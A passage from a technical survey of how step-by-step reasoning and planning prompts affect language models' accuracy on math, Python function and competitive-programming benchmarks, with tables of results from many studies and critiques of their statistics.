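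The pooled figures depend on what other researchers chose to test and publish, so the team also ran its own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and none was a reasoning model. The average scores, with no worked examples in the prompt, were:

| Kind of task | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
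| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (everyday situations described in prose) | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Results within the mathematics row vary widely. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K. On GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions that the team counted as mathematics, the models averaged about 24% with either prompt, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options.

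Most of the gain in the knowledge row came from calculation too. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro, consist of exam questions from many subjects. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On MMLU Pro, GPT-4o gained 17.7 points overall, and 17.1 of those came from the 44% of questions with an equals sign. The pattern is less consistent on the original MMLU, where the share of the gain from such questions ranged from about 10% for the weakest model to 100% for another. Users also can't rely on this split to choose a prompt in advance, since the equals sign may appear only in the model's response.

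This evidence includes little about code. In the pooled literature, code generation shares a category with translation and dialogue, so any gains on code are averaged with gains on those tasks. None of the 20 datasets requires writing a program that must pass tests.

### Handing the calculation to a program

Solving a word problem involves turning the story into a calculation and then carrying the calculation out. To find out which part the written steps help with, Sprague and colleagues had models write the calculation as a short Python program and then finish the job in different ways. They used GSM8K and a version called GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved these percentages:

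| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Write a program, then answer directly | 42.2 | 15.8 |
| Chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 |
| Write a program, then work through it step by step | 94.7 | 49.7 |
| Write a program and run it in Python | 94.4 | 68.0 |

Having a written program raised the score by only three points if the model then had to answer immediately. Nearly all of the gain came from working through the calculation, which Python did better than the model when the numbers were large. When the numbers were small, chain of thought was already nearly perfect and Python did not improve on it.

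Program execution helps only when the model writes code that runs. On FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o mini had to write its specifications in a theorem prover's language, and a quarter of them failed. It scored 62.6% with this method and 70.4% with ordinary chain of thought.

In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had models, mainly Codex, write a mixture of text and code, then used an interpreter to run the code and do the arithmetic. This beat chain of thought by about 12% on average across five sets of math word problems and three sets of financial questions. *Chain of Code* (2023) extends the method with an "LMulator", in which the language model itself simulates running code.

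A programming contest always matches the last row of the table, because the judge's computer runs the program. Contestants therefore mostly don't have to do the part of the work where written steps brought the largest gains on word problems. They still have to find the right program, and the table has no row in which the model reasons in words before writing one.

### Later models

In 2022, the choice of phrase could change a score by 60 points. Two years later, Sprague and colleagues tried four common step-by-step phrases on Llama 3.1 and found little difference between them. They also note that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out their reasoning by default when given a reasoning problem. On such systems, step-by-step prompting shows a large gain over a direct prompt only if the direct prompt stops them from writing out their reasoning.

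*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 study led by Lennart Meincke at the Wharton School, tested ordinary and reasoning models on GPQA, repeating each question many times. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step generally raised their average score a little, but it also made their answers more variable, so they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. For reasoning models, the request brought little or no gain in accuracy and made responses slower. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code.

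### Problems larger than the worked examples

GSM8K problems are short, and a contest problem may need a longer argument than any example in the prompt. Wei and colleagues found early evidence that accuracy can fall in this situation. They asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, and gave worked examples with two words. The largest PaLM model was almost perfect on two words, but solved 94.8% of the cases with three and 63.0% with four. Without written steps it failed entirely on the longer names, so they considered the result a success for written steps.

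Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, pushed the sizes much further, with a classic planning exercise called Blocksworld. In the version they used most, every block starts on the table and the model must list the moves that build one given stack. The method is trivial: find the bottom block, then add the others in order. The worked examples had stacks of two or three blocks and the test problems had 3 to 20. The researchers tried prompts from the very general to the very specific on 261 problems, and the percentages solved were:

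| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Example explaining why each move is valid | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples of building a single stack | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The bare instruction did almost nothing. Examples that spelled out a usable method helped a lot, but the gains shrank quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure. They also argue that only very specific prompts work, but their figures support this less well, because the method for any Blocksworld problem did nearly as well as the narrow one for two models and better for Claude 3 Opus.

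The same thing happened with last letters and with long arithmetic expressions made of single-digit numbers. On the arithmetic, worked examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 24% to 50% across all lengths, with most of the gain on short expressions. To check whether small errors were accumulating, the researchers tested all 118 single-digit operations whose answer is also a single digit. Every model they tried got every one right, so they concluded that the models had failed to learn the algorithm. That conclusion may be premature, because a model working through a long expression also has to find the right bracket and copy the rest correctly, and the check did not test either skill. Tracking a coin through a series of flips was the exception. Given examples of the kind Wei and colleagues had used, GPT-4-Turbo stayed above 90% until the series reached 31 flips.

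These were ordinary models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure at 20 blocks doesn't show what current models can do. The experiment is still relevant to code, because a model that loses its place in a list of 20 moves might still correctly write the few lines of code needed to build a stack of any height. An existing planning program, Fast Downward, solved every problem in the study. Blocksworld scores reflect both whether a prompt can teach a model a method and whether the model can carry it out by hand, without separating the two.

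### From short answers to whole programs

Contest problems are similar in subject to the tasks where written steps helped most. Sprague and colleagues define their symbolic category as tasks that a program could solve, such as sorting words or finding shortest paths in a graph. Both examples are standard contest material, though a contestant submits the program rather than the sorted list or the path.

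The equation experiment is the best reason to expect some gain anyway. LaMDA got the problem about the game with two halves wrong because its answer turned the story into a formula in one step. A contest statement is much harder to translate because its story is long and it doesn't name the algorithm needed. If written reasoning helps with the translation, it should help with code even though the judge's computer does the arithmetic.

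A direct prompt is a stronger baseline for code than for word problems. In the experiments by Sprague and colleagues, models given a direct prompt stated their answers within about the first 60 characters, which left almost no room for computation, whereas a model writing a program can build on each line. The only test in their collection with long, free-form responses is BiGGen Bench, where a second model grades each response from 1 to 5. For this test, the researchers asked for a plan first and removed it before grading. With planning, the share of responses graded 4 or better rose from 71.5% to 72.3%, averaged over the 14 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12 points and a small Qwen model lost 24. The responses were essays and explanations, not programs, but this is the closest these benchmarks come to testing a planning prompt.

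GSM8K and contest programming problems are also graded differently. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from GSM8K problems that LaMDA had solved, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two, which had reached the answer by luck. Once the reasoning on a GSM8K problem is right, the model only has to copy out the last number. On a contest problem, a model with a sound plan still has to write every line of the program, handle the edge cases and stay within the time limit, and a single mistake in any of these fails the whole attempt.

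## Planning prompts, and how model size and plan quality change their effect

Researchers introduced the best-known planning prompts in 2023 and reported clear gains on basic Python tasks. Later experiments varied the form of the plan, the model that writes it and the model that turns it into code. The form has mattered less than which model wrote the plan.

### Three outlines for one short function

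Suppose that a function must return the first repeated character in a string, or None if there isn't one.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, call the model twice. The first prompt shows eight solved tasks, each with a plan that the researchers wrote by hand, followed by the new task. The model imitates the examples and writes a plan. In the second call it receives the task together with its plan and writes the code. The sample plans are numbered lists in which each step is a command naming one easily coded subtask. Steps stay general, so "Check if a number is prime" is acceptable but a description of trial division is not. A plan in this style for the function might be:

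1. Loop over the characters and remember those already seen.
2. If the current character is among them, return it.
3. Return None if the loop finishes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, also use two calls but ask for something closer to code. The outline begins with the inputs and outputs and then uses only sequences, branches and loops, which are enough to build any program. The researchers chose this same function as one of their examples, with an outline equivalent to this:

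```
Input: text, a string
Output: a repeated character, or None
1: for every character c of text
2:     if c occurs at least twice in text
3:         return c
4: return None
```

In their second prompt, the researchers warn the model that the outline may contain errors and ask it to check before coding. The warning is sensible, because this outline doesn't match the program they paired with it. For the string "abba", the outline returns "a", the first character that occurs twice, while the program returns "b", the character whose second occurrence comes earliest. The wording of the task allows either reading, and the outline looks precise but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

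Yeo, Hwang and Ma, in *Chain of Grounded Objectives*, published in 2025, replaced the steps with goals. Their first prompt asks the model to write objectives for the problem, and their second adds those objectives to the problem statement. For the same function, the list might be:

- Return the first character that occurs for a second time.
- Return None if all the characters differ.
- Accept an empty string.

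These lines describe what the program must do without specifying the algorithm. Yeo and colleagues chose this style because it resembles code comments, which are common in models' training data.

### The early gains on HumanEval and MBPP

The two 2023 methods produced similar results on the two basic benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues used Codex and the cleaned-up version of MBPP, while Li, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT and 500 problems from the original. The pass@1 scores, in percent, were:

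| Prompt | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | ChatGPT, HumanEval | ChatGPT, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 48.1 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 37.1 |
| Examples with code only | 52.6 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 |
| Examples with ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 53.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Planning prompt | 60.3 | 55.7 | 60.6 | 47.0 |

A plan helped Codex with one HumanEval task, which was to write a function that finds the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. With a direct prompt, Codex copied the five sample answers from the task description, then computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. With a plan, it listed both requirements and wrote a separate function to test for primes.

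The headline gains of 25.4% for Jiang and colleagues and 13.79% for Li, Li and colleagues are relative improvements over different baselines. The 25.4% is a gain of 12.2 percentage points over a direct prompt with no examples. Compared with a prompt whose examples show only code, Self-Planning gained 7.7 points on HumanEval and 2.2 on MBPP. When HumanEval was extended with more than 100 extra tests per task, the 7.7-point lead shrank to 2.0 points.

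The 13.79% relative gain over ordinary step-by-step examples is 7.4 percentage points, and part of it may come from a difference in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The baselines wrote their code at a temperature of 0.8. The structured method wrote its outlines at 0.8 but its code at 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Less randomness in the code can by itself raise pass@1.

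Short outlines did better than detailed ones in both papers. Li, Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 55.2% on HumanEval when asked for full pseudocode and 60.6% when asked for a more abstract outline. Codex scored 61.5% with plans cut down to a few keywords and 56.4% when it expanded its plan into a detailed chain of thought before coding.

A plan also helps less when the user can make several attempts. Over ten attempts, Codex solved 75.0% of HumanEval problems with a direct prompt, 76.3% with Self-Planning and 68.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Jiang and colleagues generated only one plan for each problem, so all ten programs followed the same plan, even if it was wrong.

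Self-Planning helped more on harder tasks. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of the HumanEval problems, checked its ratings and sorted the problems into three groups. Self-Planning raised Codex's score from 65.2% to 71.2% on the easiest group, from 36.2% to 55.3% on the middle one and from 31.1% to 50.2% on the hardest. But even the hardest HumanEval problems are short functions, and current models solve nearly all of them without a plan.

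### Goals instead of steps on LiveCodeBench

Yeo and colleagues compared their method with Self-Planning and other prompts on Llama models and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each model wrote its own outline and always chose its most probable tokens. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 scored 71.6% with a direct prompt, 72.7% with Self-Planning and 74.6% with objectives. LiveCodeBench separated the methods by difficulty (pass@1, in percent):

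| Model and prompt | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 60.6 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5, own step-by-step reasoning | 65.5 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Self-Planning | 60.6 | 28.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5, objectives | 65.5 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct | 69.7 | 31.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, own step-by-step reasoning | 79.6 | 33.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Self-Planning | 81.0 | 38.1 | 15.6 |
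| Llama 3.1 70B, objectives | 80.2 | 39.9 | 17.8 |

Self-Planning raised both models' scores by 6 to 7 points on medium problems and lowered both on hard ones. Objectives did better than the direct prompt at every level. They may have done better than Self-Planning on hard problems because a list of goals doesn't commit the model to an algorithm that could be wrong. But the evidence for any difference on hard problems is thin. The percentages fit a set of 90 hard problems, which would mean GPT-3.5 solved about 18 with a direct prompt, 15 with Self-Planning and 22 with objectives. Llama would have solved about 15 with a direct prompt, 14 with Self-Planning, 16 with objectives and 18 with its own step-by-step reasoning.

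Objectives also take fewer tokens to write. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 3.1 70B used about 187 per problem for objectives, compared with 855 for a method that asked for requirements and then pseudocode.

### Five methods on six models

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of planning prompts on basic and intermediate Python tasks. They tested two pairs of open models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder with 30 and 480 billion, along with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5. Each model received a direct prompt, the bare instruction "Let's think step by step", a Self-Planning outline, a structured outline or a long chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over the six models:

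| Benchmark | Direct | "Let's think step by step" | Self-Planning | Structured outline | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 56.6 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.3 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| CodeHarmony | 67.3 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| OpenEval | 47.6 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.1 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 22.5 | 30.9 |
| MHPP | 39.0 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
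| All six | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Jin and colleagues report overall averages of 54.10% for direct prompts, 52.03% for "Let's think step by step" and 57.60% for Self-Planning. Their direct average is slightly too high because they swapped the direct and step-by-step figures for two models in their row of averages. They also summarize the gains as 5 to 12%. In percentage points, the gains over the direct prompt are 3.9 for Self-Planning, 2.8 for structured outlines and 4.7 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

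The bare instruction lowered the average scores of four models and raised those of the two weakest, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-3.5, by about a point each. Scores fell most on BigCodeBench, which has longer tasks that call many library functions. Both Qwen3 models dropped from 31.76% to 14.19% on that benchmark.

More than three quarters of Self-Planning's overall gain comes from MHPP, a set of 210 hand-written problems whose name stands for "Mostly Hard Python Problems". Their descriptions average 168 words and their reference solutions 15 lines, so they demand more than HumanEval but are not full contest problems. On the other five benchmarks, Self-Planning gained about one point on average. The MHPP scores for each model were:

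| Model | Direct | "Let's think step by step" | Self-Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8.57 | 21.90 | 37.14 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.81 | 25.71 | 52.38 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 45.24 | 39.05 | 57.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.62 | 46.19 | 61.43 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.43 | 46.19 | 65.24 |
| GPT-5 | 57.14 | 61.43 | 68.10 |

The two weakest models gained 28.6 points each and the others 11 to 14. One of the two, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, probably gained so much because its baseline was poor. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) also tested it on MHPP in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, where it solved 26.2% with their direct prompt at a temperature of 0.5. From that baseline, a score of 37.14% would be a gain of 11 points, in line with the larger models.

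### Plans borrowed from a stronger model

In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini wrote the Self-Planning and structured outlines for all six models, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long chains of thought. Only "Let's think step by step" made a model rely on its own reasoning, and it was the only one of the four methods that lowered the overall average. The gains therefore measure the value of help from another model, whereas a user who adds a planning prompt normally gets a plan from the same model that writes the code.

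Other experiments show how much this matters. In all of the rows below, the benchmark is HumanEval and the scores are pass@1 in percent:

| Model | Direct | With its own plan | With another model's plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 (13 billion parameters) | 34.0 | 30.1 | 44.9, from Codex | Jiang and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 (175 billion) | 48.1 | 50.0 | 57.1, from Codex | Jiang and colleagues |
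| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71.6 | 72.7 | not tested | Yeo and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3 | not tested | 89.0, from GPT-5-Mini | Jin and colleagues |

The 13-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 points when it followed its own plans and gained 10.9 when it followed Codex's. GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points from its own plans in one study and 20.7 from GPT-5-Mini's in another. The two GPT-3.5 experiments used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points.

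A comparison of two studies suggests that GPT-3.5's improvement on MHPP may have come largely from GPT-5-Mini's solutions. GPT-3.5 solved 52.38% of the problems with GPT-5-Mini's plans, while GPT-5-Mini solved 55.2% by itself with a direct prompt from Liu and colleagues. Anyone who could obtain those plans could have asked GPT-5-Mini for the code instead. But GPT-5 reached 68.10% with the same plans, well above what either it or GPT-5-Mini scored with a direct prompt, so a second model's plan may also give a strong model an idea it would otherwise miss. Testing this would require comparing those plans with plans from GPT-5 itself, or with a second attempt at the problem.

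A correct plan does not guarantee a correct program. Jiang and colleagues had Codex write plans from the correct code for each HumanEval problem, and found poorly described steps in only about 3% of the plans. Codex solved 74.4% of the problems in one attempt with these plans, compared with 60.3% with plans it wrote without seeing the correct code. Better planning could therefore add at most about 14 points here, and about a quarter of the problems still failed at the coding step.

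Jin and colleagues found similar failures when a small and a large model from the same family received the same structured outline. In 174 cases, only one of the two models passed, and about two thirds of the time it was the larger one. Most failures involved data types, list positions or unusual inputs. For example, when asked to find the second-smallest number in a list, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B left out the final check for lists whose elements are all the same. In another case, the 32-billion-parameter model used a more elegant method for multiplying fractions but did not import the library it needed.

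### Good and bad plans with the same template

Jin and colleagues then varied the quality of the plan. They used the same template for two sets of outlines, one from GPT-5-Mini, averaging 380 tokens, and one from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write outlines, averaging 150. The tasks were versions of HumanEval problems in 12 programming languages. Some of their figures mix averages over different groups of languages, but those for JavaScript, Perl, PHP, Python and Ruby are consistent. The average scores for these five languages, in percent, were:

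| Model writing the code | Direct | Small model's outline | GPT-5-Mini's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.75 | 52.25 | 68.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.75 | 61.25 | 64.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 74.50 | 69.75 | 78.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 76.50 | 71.00 | 80.25 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 79.50 | 77.00 | 83.50 |
| GPT-5 | 86.00 | 81.00 | 84.75 |

All six models did worse with the small model's outlines than with no outline. Five did better with GPT-5-Mini's outlines than with none, while GPT-5 lost 1.25 points. The models followed weak plans even when they could have written a better program without them. The two sets of outlines differed in length as well as author, so the experiment can't show whether the small model's were wrong or just lacked detail.

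### Explanations of known contest solutions

Experiments on contest problems can give the model a plan known to be right. In *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*, Li, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a problem and a correct human program and asked it to explain the program at several levels of detail. They then gave GPT-3.5 one part of the explanation, without any code, as a hint for solving the problem. Their test set was the 165 problems of CodeContests, all newer than the model's training data.

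For comparison, a step-by-step prompt had GPT-3.5 work by itself from a summary of the problem to a choice of algorithm, an argument for its correctness and finally the program. The percentages solved were:

| What GPT-3.5 received | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| The problem and the step-by-step prompt | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| The name of the algorithm | 1.8 | 6.1 |
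| The running time of the solution | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| The solution in one sentence | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| A paragraph explaining the solution | 6.1 | 23.6 |
| A step-by-step description of the program | 13.3 | 42.4 |

The step-by-step prompt raised the number of problems GPT-3.5 solved within ten attempts from 10 to 15. In most of the failures, the model made a mistake very early in its reasoning, and everything after it was wrong. Giving it a description of a correct program raised the number solved to 70, so it could implement many solutions that it could not find on its own.

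Naming the algorithm didn't help at all, and one of the problems suggests why. The program is given a list of non-zero integers and must decide whether the list can be sorted by repeatedly swapping the signs of any two numbers with opposite signs. Since the minus signs can go anywhere, the best choice is to move them all to the front, and the program only has to check whether the result is sorted. In its explanation, GPT-3.5 named the algorithm as a simple implementation of the problem statement, a description that would not help a solver because it leaves out the useful observation about the minus signs.

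The descriptions also made slow programs less common. Among the programs that passed the example tests, 48.9% exceeded the time limit when GPT-3.5 had only the problem, 47.6% when it had the step-by-step prompt, and 11.4% when it had a description of the solution. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason about the algorithm thus hardly reduced its use of brute force.

The 42.4% is less impressive for two reasons. First, each of the ten attempts used an explanation of a different human solution, so the model had up to ten correct approaches to draw on. With the one-sentence hint, ten attempts solved 13.9% of the problems when each used a different solution, but 6.7% when all ten used the same explanation. Second, the hints didn't help with the hardest problems, and almost 45% of the set is rated above 2000 on Codeforces. On the easiest problems, the one-sentence hint raised the share solved from about 30%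 to about 70%.

### Small models and instruction tuning

Size alone doesn't determine how a model responds to a step-by-step prompt. A base model has only learned to continue text, whereas developers train an instruction-tuned model further to carry out requests. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, compared both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes. They placed the comment "Think step by step" before each problem and allowed at most 512 tokens for the answer. On HumanEval the pass@1 scores, in percent, were:

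| Parameters | Version | Direct | "Think step by step" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| 7 billion | Base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| 14 billion | Base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| 1.5 billion | Instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | Instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| 14 billion | Instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |

The same prompt helped the smallest base model but hurt its instruction-tuned version. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the effect on the instruction-tuned models was too small to distinguish from chance. The base models improved, but from very low scores, and even the largest gain left the 14-billion-parameter base model at barely half the score its instruction-tuned version got with a direct prompt.

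On 381 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench, the smallest base model's score rose from 2.4% to 5.8%, while its instruction-tuned version's score fell from 14.4% to 11.8%, though the fall may be due to chance. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model family. Two 1.3-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Coder showed no significant change on any benchmark, and the base version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama lost 6.7 points on HumanEval.

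Part of the loss comes from answers cut off at the length limit. With the step-by-step prompt, the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of answers cut off rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the cut-off answers passed. But even if the additional 7.9% would all have passed otherwise, they would explain only about half of the 15.2-point loss. Pass rates also fell among the answers that finished within the limit, so for this small model the reasoning itself made the code worse.

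The smallest base model, by contrast, wrote shorter answers with the added comment and hit the limit less often. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that it treats the comment as documentation preceding code, while the instruction-tuned version responds to it as an instruction to explain. This fits their data, but they can't confirm it without access to the training data.

### Pseudocode written by the model itself

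Liu and colleagues tested planning without outside help. Their planning prompt had each model write pseudocode before its program, and their direct prompt allowed only code. On MHPP, pass@1 for models at a temperature of 0.5 changed as follows (the setting does not apply to the two GPT-5 models, which they tested separately):

| Model | Direct | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 17.1 | 8.1 |
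| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.2 | 49.0 |

Four of the five models did worse when they had to write their own pseudocode. GPT-5-Mini lost 6.2 points, although its plans had helped every model on this benchmark in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Nano are reasoning models, so they may already have planned the program before writing the pseudocode. If so, the planning prompt adds little new thinking and another chance to make a mistake.

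Planning helped in some cases. DeepSeek-Coder improved from 7.4% to 10.4% on 298 BigCodeBench tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 36.2% to 43.8% on MHPP with ten attempts. Across all the paired results, however, the difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.705). Liu and colleagues still reject the hypothesis of no difference because the effect varies between models. Their test doesn't support that conclusion, since some variation between models would appear by chance even if the prompts were equally good.

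A small wording change had a larger effect than planning on Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues added a note to the direct prompt that the problem description might contain typos or paraphrases. Pass@1 on MHPP rose from 26.2% to 32.4%, even though the descriptions in this test contained neither. With the same note, the planning prompt scored 31.0%.

They also altered the descriptions in seven ways that preserved the meaning. Translating a description into another language and back changed scores by an average of 10.3% with direct prompts and 6.4% with planning prompts. Changing the grammatical endings of words changed scores by 10.1% and 22.1%, respectively. These figures are relative and count improvements as well as losses, so they measure how unstable the results are, not how much the alterations lowered scores. Neither kind of prompt was consistently more stable.

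In one example from Liu and colleagues, flipping the case of some letters in the problem description led Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to a different plan. The problem gives each task a start time and a length, and the program must repeatedly choose the shortest waiting task. From the original description, the model planned to put all the tasks in a queue ordered by length, which ignores the start times. From the altered one, it planned to track the current time and choose only among tasks whose start time had arrived. That plan was better, but the program they print never removes a finished task from the list, so its loop never ends.

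## Prompt comparisons on competition problems

Most tasks in those planning experiments ask for one short function. A competition problem also requires the model to find an algorithm, so written reasoning can help more and a wrong idea does more harm. Researchers have compared step-by-step and direct prompts on such problems since 2023. For GPT-4o alone, the measured effect of step-by-step prompting ranges from a gain of 8.5 points to a loss of 9.2.

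### Codeforces problems that GPT-4 had not seen

Huang and colleagues tested prompts on problems released after October 2021, which was after GPT-4's training cutoff, so contamination is unlikely. Their ordinary prompt asked for a C++ program and an explanation of the algorithm. Their step-by-step prompt asked for the explanation first, including running time, memory use and edge cases, and then the program. The experiment therefore mostly compares explaining before coding with explaining afterwards. The earlier LaMDA experiment on word problems suggests that this order matters, since reasoning written after the answer did not help there.

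GPT-4 solved 11.54% of the easiest problems, rated 800 to 1100, with the ordinary prompt and 16.21% with the step-by-step prompt. These percentages fit a set of about 364 problems, which would mean 42 and 59 solved. If we treat the two runs as independent, the gap is a little under two standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. On problems rated 1700 to 2400, GPT-4 had one attempt at each and solved none with either prompt, so we can infer little from them about the prompt's effect.

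Worked examples barely improved GPT-4's results. The researchers collected 1,048 older easy problems that GPT-4 had solved with the step-by-step prompt, and placed three of them, with their solutions, before each new problem. GPT-4 solved 13.73% of the new problems when the three examples were chosen at random, and 16.48% when they were the ones whose statements most resembled the new problem. The latter was one more problem than it solved with no examples. Contest authors try not to repeat themselves, so even the most similar old problem may give little help with a new one.

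Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 remove the story from each problem statement before solving it. Its score on the easy problems fell from 11.54% to 11.14%, and it still solved none of the difficult ones. If written reasoning helped mainly by turning a long story into a precise task, this step should have helped too. Perhaps GPT-4 lost necessary details when it shortened the text, but the result does not support the idea that the story was the obstacle.

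### Several ideas instead of one

A single chain of thought commits the model to one approach. In *Think Outside the Code*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) tried a method they named Brainstorm, which generates many approaches and chooses among them. ChatGPT first answers four differently worded prompts, each asking for a solution idea in plain language rather than code. A second, smaller model ranks the ideas by how likely they are to lead to a correct program, and ChatGPT then writes code from the highest-ranked idea.

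One example problem asks for two positive integers that add up to n and have the smallest possible least common multiple. ChatGPT first suggested trying every pair, which is too slow. It then suggested splitting n as evenly as possible, which is wrong. For n = 9, that gives 4 and 5, with a least common multiple of 20, while 3 and 6 have a least common multiple of 6. Its third suggestion, making one number the largest factor of n other than n itself, was correct.

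The table compares Brainstorm with a direct prompt and an ordinary step-by-step prompt, with results in percent. APPS is a collection of problems from contest and practice sites, sorted into three difficulty levels.

| Benchmark | Measure | Direct | Step-by-step | Brainstorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | pass@1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| CodeContests | pass@100 | 18.2 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| APPS, introductory | pass@1 | 51.8 | 42.7 | 46.5 |
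| APPS, interview | pass@1 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| APPS, competition | pass@1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| APPS, competition | pass@100 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 52.6 |

The ordinary step-by-step prompt lowered pass@1 on every set and raised pass@100 on the hard ones. Brainstorm raised both on hard problems but did worse than the direct prompt on the two easier levels of APPS. Li, Xue and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had seen many similar easy problems in training and could solve them without intermediate steps. Brainstorm's gains also depend on a trained ranking model, which someone who only changes the prompt does not have. For CodeContests, the researchers trained this model on about 8,000 ideas that had led to correct programs and 33,000 that had not.

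### Sixty-three combinations of prompts

Zheng and colleagues tested the widest range of prompts on competition problems. They used eight reasoning prompts, which the model answers before it writes code, and six instructions, which shape how it writes the code. The reasoning prompts include restating the problem in bullet points, explaining how the sample inputs lead to the sample outputs, guessing which algorithm tags fit, and describing helper functions without implementing them. The instructions include commenting every line, double-checking the constraints, writing a weak solution followed by a better one, and thinking step by step to propose a clever algorithm. Either the reasoning prompt or the instruction can be omitted, which gives 9 × 7 = 63 combinations, including the plain baseline with neither.

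For each of four Llama models, the researchers generated 200 programs per problem on the CodeContests test set. They then identified the best and worst combinations for each model by pass@100. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Measure | Baseline | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | pass@1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | pass@100 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
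| Llama 3.0 70B | pass@1 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | pass@100 | 23.8 | 21.0 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@100 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 26.1 |
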